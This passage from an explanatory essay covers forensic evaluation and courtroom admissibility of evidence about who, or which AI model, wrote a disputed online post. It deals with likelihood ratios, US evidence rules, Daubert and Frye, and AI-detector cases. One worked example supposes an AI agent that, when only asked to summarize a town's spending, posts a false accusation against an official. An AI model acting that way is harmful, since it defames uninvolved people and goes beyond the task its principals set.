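| 100 to 1,000 | Moderately strong | Appreciably more probable | Much more probable |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Strong | Much more probable | Very much more probable |
| 10,000 to 1,000,000 | Very strong | Far more probable | No term |
| Over 1,000,000 | Extremely strong | Exceedingly more probable | No term |

"Much more probable" therefore means a ratio in the hundreds in England and Wales, but in the thousands on ENFSI's scale. Such scales are only conventions, as the US DNA analysis working group SWGDAM acknowledges, so the report should include the whole scale. ENFSI also warns that readers may take "weak support" for one explanation as strong support for the other. It requires the examiner to work out the ratio before choosing words to fit it, and to indicate the ratio's order of magnitude.

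### Are numbers justified for language evidence?

*Advancing a paradigm shift in evaluation of forensic evidence* reports that the vast majority of experts in forensic inference and statistics favour likelihood ratios, as do the Royal Statistical Society and the American Statistical Association. An expert who reports a ratio leaves the prior odds to the court, and other experts can test the method on texts of known authorship.

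When examiners state the strength of evidence only in words, they can overstate it without readers noticing. *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?* describes a pair of face photographs for which most examiners reported "strong support" that they showed the same person. The calculated likelihood ratio was about 27, which is only moderate support on ENFSI's scale.

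Sceptics can reply that language evidence seldom comes with the data needed to calculate a number. Barlow and colleagues acknowledge that the number also depends partly on which texts the examiner chose for calibration. Results may not carry over between languages either. Mikros describes a comparison in which the same people wrote on the same topics in English and Greek, and attribution was significantly more accurate in English. According to Ghatpande and colleagues, nobody had applied the likelihood-ratio framework to authorship in a language other than English before their Japanese study.

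*The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) sets out the usual formula, in which the court multiplies its own prior odds by the expert's likelihood ratio. Some statisticians object that Bayes' theorem describes how a person should update their own beliefs, and gives a juror no reason to adopt someone else's ratio. It is also still unclear how well jurors understand these ratios, whether they are expressed in numbers or in words.

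These doubts are good reasons to avoid precise figures, but weaker reasons to stop comparing two explanations. An examiner who writes "strong support" has still judged how probable the findings are under each explanation, but has made that judgement harder to check.

The standards differ on how examiners should express the strength of evidence when they have only experience to rely on. ENFSI wants them to express even personal probabilities as numbers. The Forensic Science Regulator allows two significant figures for a ratio of 10 or more if the data are good, an order of magnitude if the data are limited, and only words if there are no data. The Regulator's approach suits language evidence better, because examiners rarely learn who wrote the texts in their past cases and so cannot tell how accurate their estimates are.

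### Wording the conclusion

Suppose the examiner of the wiki post has only its text, and has tested the detector and the style comparison on 1,000 suitable texts from each source. A short conclusion might read:

> I compared the explanation that model M produced the wording of this post with the explanation that a regular contributor to the wiki wrote it without using a language model. The detector flagged the post, and its style matched M's. In my tests, both results occurred in 600 of 1,000 texts by M and five of 1,000 by contributors. The findings are therefore about 120 times more probable under the first explanation than under the second, although the true figure could be from about 60 to 300. I describe this as moderate support for the first explanation on the attached ENFSI scale. I assumed that nobody had imitated M's style. I did not compare M with other models, and these findings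 do not show who operated an agent or what anyone asked it to write.

A ratio of 120 is just inside the "moderately strong" band. The examiner chose the lower term because the tests cannot rule out a ratio of 60.

Now suppose that the wiki, the cloud company and the provider all produce their records. The examiner can answer a different question, and much more firmly:

> I considered whether the session identified in the appendix or another source submitted this post. The provider's transcript contains the full text of the post in a command to submit the wiki's edit form. The wiki saved the same text two seconds later, from the address and port that the cloud company had assigned to that session. If these records are genuine, I see no plausible source other than that session. The provider's records list the model as M and the account as company X's. The instructions in the transcript were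 to summarize the town's spending, and the accusation first appears in the model's output. I cannot tell who typed the instructions, or whether anyone directed the agent by a route that the transcript does not cover.

This is a categorical opinion. The Forensic Science Regulator permits one if there is no reasonable alternative, generally only on questions of source. The examiner must also state the remaining uncertainty. ENFSI's guideline does not cover categorical conclusions. Even with the transcript, the examiner should not write that X "libelled" the official, because that is for the court to decide.

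A result can be inconclusive for two reasons, and the word "inconclusive" alone does not distinguish them. If the examiner has evaluated the findings and the likelihood ratio is close to 1, the report can say:

> These findings are about equally probable under both explanations, so they do not help to decide between them.

If the examiner has no basis for assigning a ratio, perhaps because the post is a 15-token note, the wording should be different:

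> I know of no suitable tests on texts of this length and kind. I therefore cannot evaluate the findings, and I express no opinion on whether a person or a model wrote this post.

In either case, the examiner should not resort to writing "the post is consistent with AI authorship", because the post may be just as consistent with a human author.

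## Getting the conclusion admitted in court

A judge can keep even a carefully worded conclusion from a jury. The party offering it must first authenticate the post, which means showing that the exhibit is what the party says it is, such as a message that appeared on a wiki on a particular day. If an expert gives an opinion on who or what wrote the post, the party must also show that the opinion is reliable, and even an excellent style comparison is unreliable if the expert worked from a forged screenshot.

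### Authenticating the post

Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence sets a low standard for authentication in US federal courts. A party offering an exhibit needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the exhibit is what the party claims. The party can call a witness who saw the page, point to distinctive contents and circumstances, or describe a process that produces accurate results, such as the software that saves a wiki's edits. The other side can still argue to the jury that the exhibit is fake.

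How much a party must show depends on what it claims. An edit history may be enough to show that a text appeared at 14:02, but an account name is not enough to show that company X's agent posted it. In *United States v. Vayner* (2014), a federal appeals court overturned a conviction because prosecutors had shown the jury a social media profile with the defendant's name and photograph but had too little evidence that the profile was his. Account names such as "OAIResearchMar26" on the German wiki would likewise be too little evidence of who controlled the accounts.

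The opponent also needs more than the general point that anyone can fake a post. Furman (2026), a federal judge who chairs the committee that drafts changes to the evidence rules, cites *United States v. Peterson* (2019) in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*. In that case, an appeals court agreed that a trial judge could exclude a demonstration of how easy it is to fake a text message, because nothing connected the demonstration with the messages at issue. An opponent would have a much better argument if they could show that the disputed post first appeared the day after the researchers published the agents' names and phrases.

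### What a certificate can replace

Since 2017, Rules 902(13) and 902(14) have let a party use a written certificate instead of a live witness. Under Rule 902(13), a qualified person certifies that a record came from an electronic process that produces accurate results, such as a server's logging software. Under Rule 902(14), a qualified person certifies that a copy matches the original data, usually by comparing hashes. The party must give the other side notice and a chance to inspect the records.

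A certificate does not show who wrote a message. In *United States v. Browne* (2016), prosecutors had a certificate from Facebook for a set of chat logs. The appeals court held that the certificate could help show that the accounts had exchanged the messages at the logged times, but that prosecutors needed other evidence that Browne was the writer. They had such evidence, including testimony from people he had chatted with. Similarly, an AI provider's certificate for an agent's session would not show who had typed the instructions.

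A certificate also doesn't make the contents reliable. A detector's printout can be an authentic record of the detector's output even if that output is wrong. Rule 901 blurs the distinction between authenticity and reliability a little, because its example about processes requires "an accurate result". *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, a study of federal opinions from January 2020 to April 2026, discusses the criticism that this wording confuses authentication with reliability.

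An opposing party can also object that logs are hearsay, meaning out-of-court statements offered as proof that they are true. The federal definition covers only statements by people, so courts generally do not treat an automatic timestamp as hearsay. A name that a customer typed into a registration form is a person's statement, so it can be hearsay. The business records exception may cover what the company itself recorded, but it does not by itself make the customer's statement admissible as true.

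In a criminal trial, the defendant also has a constitutional right to question witnesses. Furman describes *Smith v. Arizona* (2024) as barring an expert from telling the jury what an absent analyst stated in a report made for the prosecution. Lower courts disagree on whether the expert may still rely on such a report without disclosing it. An AI company's investigator who analyses an account for prosecutors should therefore be ready to testify.

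### The standard for expert opinion

Expert opinion has to meet a higher standard. Under Rule 702, the party offering it must show the judge that, more likely than not:

1. the expert's knowledge will help the jury;
2. the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
3. it comes from reliable principles and methods;
4. the opinion reflects a reliable application of them to the case.

A December 2023 amendment added the words "more likely than not". According to Furman, many courts had been leaving these questions to the jury instead of deciding them first. The amendment also changed the fourth requirement, which had covered how the expert applied the method and now covers the opinion itself. If an examiner's tests support a likelihood ratio of 120 but the examiner wants to testify that model M "definitely" wrote the post, the court may therefore exclude that opinion even if the tests were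 sound.

Federal courts judge a method by the factors in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1993 Supreme Court decision. They consider whether the method can be and has been tested, whether other experts have reviewed published work on it, how often it is wrong, whether any standards control its use, and whether scientists in the field generally accept it.

In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Supreme Court extended the judge's duty to experts who rely on technical skill or experience, and stressed that the factors are flexible. A linguist who reads a text closely instead of computing a score must therefore also show that their method is reliable. Mikros concludes that authorship methods need empirical validation and clearly measured error rates to remain admissible.

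### Where the proposed AI rules stand

Rule 702 covers an expert who relies on an AI tool, but may not cover a non-expert witness who does the same. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) reproduces a law professor's example, in which a police officer testifies that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. A forum moderator who pastes a post into an AI-text detector and brings the printout to court would be a similar case.

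Proposed Rule 707 would apply the requirements of Rule 702 to AI output that a party offers without an expert. The May 2026 draft from Furman's committee would ordinarily still require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The draft defines artificial intelligence as a system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, so it would cover a detector's output but probably not an ordinary server log.

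The note accompanying the draft lists questions for the judge: whether the training data represent the population in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, whether anyone can reproduce the output, and whether independent evaluators and the opposing party have had access to the system. A detector like Pangram would do fairly well on independent evaluation, because several outside groups have tested it, but badly on reproduction if its maker had withdrawn the version that scored the post.

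The professor in the example, Jeffrey Bellin, looks to the hearsay rule instead. Furman's committee thinks the rule probably does not apply, because the usual remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a program.

Neither approach is law. According to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, proposed Rule 707 was open to public comment from August 2025 to February 2026. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026) records two hearings and more than 70 written comments. Most commenters objected that the original term, "machine-generated" evidence, was too broad. A few saw no problem to solve yet, but the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already using AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

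In May, the committee decided to study its new draft further instead of publishing it. The *Summary of the Report of the Judicial Conference Committee on Rules* (2026) still listed the rule as under consideration in September. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's work on AI rules. An examiner in December 2026 should therefore prepare for the existing rules.

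The same is true of the deepfake proposal, a possible Rule 901(c). A party who claimed that generative AI had fabricated an exhibit would first need enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that it had. The party offering the exhibit would then have to persuade the judge that it was more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than usual.

The draft covers text as well as images and sound. A post written by an AI agent is authentic if the party offering it says an agent wrote it. The rule would matter more if a party offered emails as a suspect's known writing and the suspect said a model had generated them. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) lists eight kinds of evidence that the committee's reporter suggested could justify an inquiry. They include inconsistent timestamps, a missing original file and gaps in the chain of custody, but not a detector's score.

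The committee has held back partly because few judges have encountered the problem. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that only 15 of the 931 judges who answered a survey had dealt with a deepfake challenge. Brinsa explains that the question covered photographs, video and audio. The figure therefore excludes text, as well as any fakes that nobody noticed.

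Judges can consult the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, whose new edition has a chapter on AI. *What the New Reference Manual for Scientific Evidence Teaches Us About AI* (Dellefave, 2026) reports that the manual describes judges as "AI gatekeepers" who are likely to apply familiar rules, including Rule 702 and Rule 403, which lets a judge exclude evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice or confusion substantially outweighs its value. Dellefave also expects disputes over access to algorithms and training data, so an examiner who plans to use a commercial detector should ask in advance what its maker would disclose.

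### Frye states, England and Germany

Several US states, including New York, Illinois, Pennsylvania and Washington, still use the test from *Frye v. United States* (1923), which requires a novel scientific method to be generally accepted in its field. The parties therefore often argue about which field counts. In *State v. Puloka* (2024), a judge in Washington excluded a video that a defence expert had enhanced with AI software, because forensic video analysts did not generally accept the technique. With an AI-text detector, the lawyers could argue over whether the relevant field is machine learning, forensic linguistics or both.

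In *Matter of Weber* (2024), another state case, an expert had checked a damages calculation with Microsoft Copilot but could not recall the prompt. The New York court put one question to Copilot on three computers and got three slightly different answers. The judge held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it, and that it should go through a Frye hearing. An examiner who asks a language model whether a post is machine-written should save the prompt, the model version and every answer, including those from repeated runs.

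England and Wales have no general statute that sets a reliability test for experts. Under the common law, expert evidence must help with something outside ordinary knowledge, and the expert must be qualified and impartial. In criminal cases, the evidence must also have a sufficiently reliable scientific basis. Under judges' practice directions, criminal courts should consider the quality of the data, the validity of the method and whether the expert has allowed for uncertainty. These factors overlap with Daubert's, but English courts have tended to exclude less evidence as unreliable. In civil cases, a party needs the court's permission to use an expert.

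Server logs have been easy to use as evidence in England because courts have traditionally presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise. The Post Office scandal, in which faulty accounting software led to hundreds of wrongful convictions, showed the danger of this presumption. In January 2025, the government asked for views on changing how criminal courts treat computer evidence.

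In Germany, judges weigh evidence freely, and the court usually appoints the expert. German courts hold no separate admissibility hearing like the one under *Daubert*. The judges explain in a written judgment why they found the evidence convincing, and a higher court can overturn the judgment if its reasoning has gaps.

That freedom has limits. In 1998, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that polygraph tests were wholly unsuitable as evidence. The next year, it set minimum standards for psychologists who assess whether a witness's account is true. They must start from the hypothesis that the account is false and reject it only if it no longer fits the facts. An examiner who starts from the hypothesis that someone other than the suspect wrote a post would follow similar logic.

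### Authorship evidence from the Unabomber to text messages

The best-known American authorship comparison only had to support a search warrant. In 1996, the FBI applied to search Ted Kaczynski's cabin in Montana, with an affidavit that compared the Unabomber's manifesto with writings Kaczynski's family had supplied. The affidavit also described his movements and background. A warrant requires probable cause, which is roughly a fair probability of finding evidence. Kaczynski's lawyers challenged the search, but the judge upheld it. He pleaded guilty in 1998, so no jury had to decide how much the comparison proved.

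A linguist for the defence had argued that anyone making the same case might use the same words. According to the linguist Malcolm Coulthard, the FBI replied by searching the web for the twelve shared items. About three million documents contained at least one. Only 69 contained all twelve, and every one was a copy of the manifesto. This makes a chance match look unlikely, but a better comparison than random web pages would have been long essays against modern technology, which may be more likely to contain words such as "propaganda", one of the twelve.

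A trial court was less willing to accept similar analysis. In *United States v. Van Wyk* (2000), prosecutors in New Jersey wanted James Fitzgerald, an FBI agent who had worked on the Unabomber comparison, to testify that the defendant had written a set of threatening letters. The judge found that the method lacked a known error rate and recognised standards. The judge allowed Fitzgerald to describe similarities and differences between the texts, and to explain from experience how common they were, but not to say who wrote the letters.

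Under this compromise, an expert who lists shared features and then stops leaves the jury to draw the conclusion that the judge thought unreliable, with no error rate to guide them. A calibrated likelihood ratio would help jurors more and would answer the judge's main objection. The ruling also does not bind other courts.

In England, Coulthard testified in *R v Hodgson*, the 2008 trial of David Hodgson for the murder of Jenny Nicholl. Messages sent from Nicholl's phone after she disappeared used "me" and "meself" where she normally wrote "my" and "myself", and Hodgson's own messages shared such features. In Coulthard's opinion, the messages were unlike Nicholl's and compatible with Hodgson's. The jury heard this along with other evidence and convicted Hodgson.

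Hodgson's trial shows that an English jury may hear such a comparison, but it doesn't show how often such comparisons are wrong. The evidence that Nicholl was not the writer was stronger than the evidence that Hodgson was, because many people in northern England say "meself" and a third person could have matched too.

### AI detectors in student cases

Most of the well-known rulings on AI detectors come from disputes about schoolwork. Orion Newby, a first-year student at Adelphi University in New York, received a zero for a history essay in November 2024 after Turnitin's detector gave it an AI score of 100%. His parents tried two other detectors, and both reported a 0% chance of AI writing. The university recorded a violation and sent him to a plagiarism workshop. In January, *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (Marber, 2026) annulled the finding and ordered the university to clear his record.

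The judge reviewed Adelphi's disciplinary decision without deciding who had written the essay. New York courts give private universities wide discretion over discipline, and consider only whether a university acted arbitrarily or failed to substantially follow its own rules. Adelphi had denied Newby an adviser, ignored his detector results and let the official who issued the finding also decide the appeal. After the finding, the professor had emailed Newby to recommend that he contest it, which the judge thought undermined the accusation.

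The judge did not rule on the university's claim, reported by Newsday, that Turnitin was "reliable, accurate and an important tool". The university's mistake was to disregard the contrary results, and it might have been entitled to prefer Turnitin's result after considering them. The two results of 0% are not strong evidence either, unless someone knows how often those detectors miss machine-written essays.

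The body that reviews student complaints in England and Wales has found similar faults. Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool* describes an international student whose university had not considered whether Turnitin might be less reliable for non-native English speakers. The body found the complaint only partly justified, because a separate finding of collusion against the student was reasonable. The body is not a court, and its decisions do not settle what evidence a court would admit.

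Other records can make a detector's result much less important. In *Harris v. Adams* (2024), a federal judge in Massachusetts refused to order a school to change a pupil's grade. Turnitin had flagged the assignment, but the assignment also cited books that did not exist, and its revision history recorded only 52 minutes of work, compared with seven to nine hours for most of the class. The judge was deciding whether the family was likely to win the lawsuit, not whether a jury could hear the detector's result.

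Lawyers may use detectors without offering the results in evidence. *Defense by ChatGPT* (Cole, 2026) mentions the US Department of Justice using the detector Pangram. This suggests interest in the tool, but is not a ruling that its results are admissible.

### The Daubert factors, method by method

The five main kinds of evidence about a disputed post have different strengths under the Daubert factors.

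| Method | Testing | Peer review | Error rate | Standards | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-text detectors | Good on articles and essays, very little on agents' notes | Mixed, because products change and makers keep details private | Low for the best detectors on long prose, often unknown for short notes | No common threshold or rule for fixing the version | Disputed, partly because older detectors did badly |
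| Model attribution | Good when the source is a listed candidate, weaker when it is missing | Growing, but much of the work is very recent | Low among listed candidates, high for missing sources and close relatives | No agreed way to choose candidates | Little sign of acceptance for casework |
| Watermarks | Good for open versions, little public testing of providers' own detectors | Good for the main schemes | False positives can be set low, but misses range from under 1% to about 80% | Each provider has its own scheme and keys | Researchers accept the principle, but courts have little experience of it |
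| Stylometry | Long history of tests on known authors, but few with AI-assisted writing | Large literature | Measurable, but varies with length, genre and language | Good guidance on reporting, no agreed pass mark | Likelihood ratios have wide support, claims of unique style do not |
| Provider logs | An examiner can search for texts known to be in them | Seldom relevant to routine records | Seldom published, with human mismatches a likely source | Certificates, hashes and custody records | Courts routinely use computer records |

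A method can be reliable enough for one post but not for another, and the factors are not added up into a score. The Supreme Court held in *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997) that a judge may exclude an opinion if the gap between the data and the conclusion is too great. An expert could rely on Desai and colleagues' large test of Pangram to support a finding about a 700-word news article, but the gap would be too great if the finding were about a 15-token wiki note.

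Model attribution is the hardest of the five to defend because its error rate depends heavily on which candidates the examiner included. Testimony that a post resembles company X's models more than four others might be acceptable if the jury also learns how often the method misattributes texts from models outside the list. An examiner would need much stronger evidence to testify that X's model wrote the post, especially if another company's model writes in nearly the same style.

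The mathematics behind a watermark result can be simple to explain, but the other side can't check the result alone because the key is secret. The court could order the provider to test control texts that the opposing expert supplies without disclosing which ones are watermarked. If the provider refuses, the judge has a good reason to exclude the result.

The case for admitting stylometry is stronger now than it was in Van Wyk's trial, because an examiner can report Cllr, explain which features contributed to the score and test the method on similar texts. A judge should still exclude a comparison that doesn't account for a suspect's use of a chatbot.

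Routine provider logs usually do not need to pass the Daubert test, because introducing them does not require expert opinion. The test becomes relevant when an expert interprets the logs, for example by matching a wiki edit to one of several sessions that shared an address. That expert should be able to explain the matching rule and how often it picks the wrong session.

### Should a judge admit a weak method?

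Weak evidence can still be useful. Suppose a style test matches 30% of texts by model M and 10% of texts by human contributors, which gives a likelihood ratio of 3. If the other evidence makes it equally likely that M or a human contributor wrote the post, a match raises the probability that M wrote it to 75%. Evidence is relevant if it makes a fact more or less probable, so the match is relevant.

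In *Daubert*, the Supreme Court described cross-examination, contrary evidence and careful jury instructions as the traditional ways to attack "shaky but admissible evidence". If a court excludes a modest test, the jury may also be left with worse evidence, such as a witness's impression that the post "sounds like ChatGPT". Exclusion can harm defendants too, because a person accused of running an agent may need a weak test that points to another source to raise a reasonable doubt.

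The case for exclusion rests on two American reviews of forensic science. In 2009, the National Research Council found that no forensic method except DNA analysis had been rigorously shown to link evidence to a specific person or source consistently and with a high degree of certainty. Judges had been admitting bite-mark analysis, hair comparison and other methods for decades, so cross-examination had not been enough to expose their weaknesses.

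In 2016, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) went further, arguing that a method that compares features needs studies showing that it is repeatable, reproducible and accurate, and that experience cannot replace those studies. It regarded a statement that two samples match as scientifically meaningless without an estimate of the method's accuracy. Neither review assessed stylometry or AI detectors, but PCAST's argument applies to any method that compares features.

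PCAST also wanted juries to hear both the error rate measured in a study and how high the true rate could plausibly be. In one large fingerprint study, the false-positive rate was about 1 in 600, but the true rate could have been as high as 1 in 306. In another, the measured rate was 1 in 24, and the true rate could have been as high as 1 in 18. A jury that heard only about the first study would get a much better impression of the method than one that heard about both.

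The size of the study matters even more for the weak style test. If its 10% false-match rate came from three matches among 30 human texts, the true rate could be as high as about 24%, which would make the likelihood ratio only 1.25. A juror who hears the word "match" may give the result far more weight than that ratio supports.

The US Justice Department rejected much of PCAST's analysis in 2021, and many courts still admit methods that PCAST criticised, though some limit what the expert may conclude. In *Abruquah v. State* (2023), Maryland's highest court held that a firearms examiner should not have been allowed to testify, with no caveats, that bullets came from a particular gun.

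A court should admit a weak method only if someone has measured how weak it is. A style test that gives a likelihood ratio of 3, based on hundreds of texts like the disputed one, can help a jury that also hears the test's error rates. If a comparison method is untested, cross-examination cannot establish how often it is wrong, and the judge should exclude the expert's conclusion. The judge should also exclude it if the only known error rate comes from much longer texts, older models or writers unlike those in the case.
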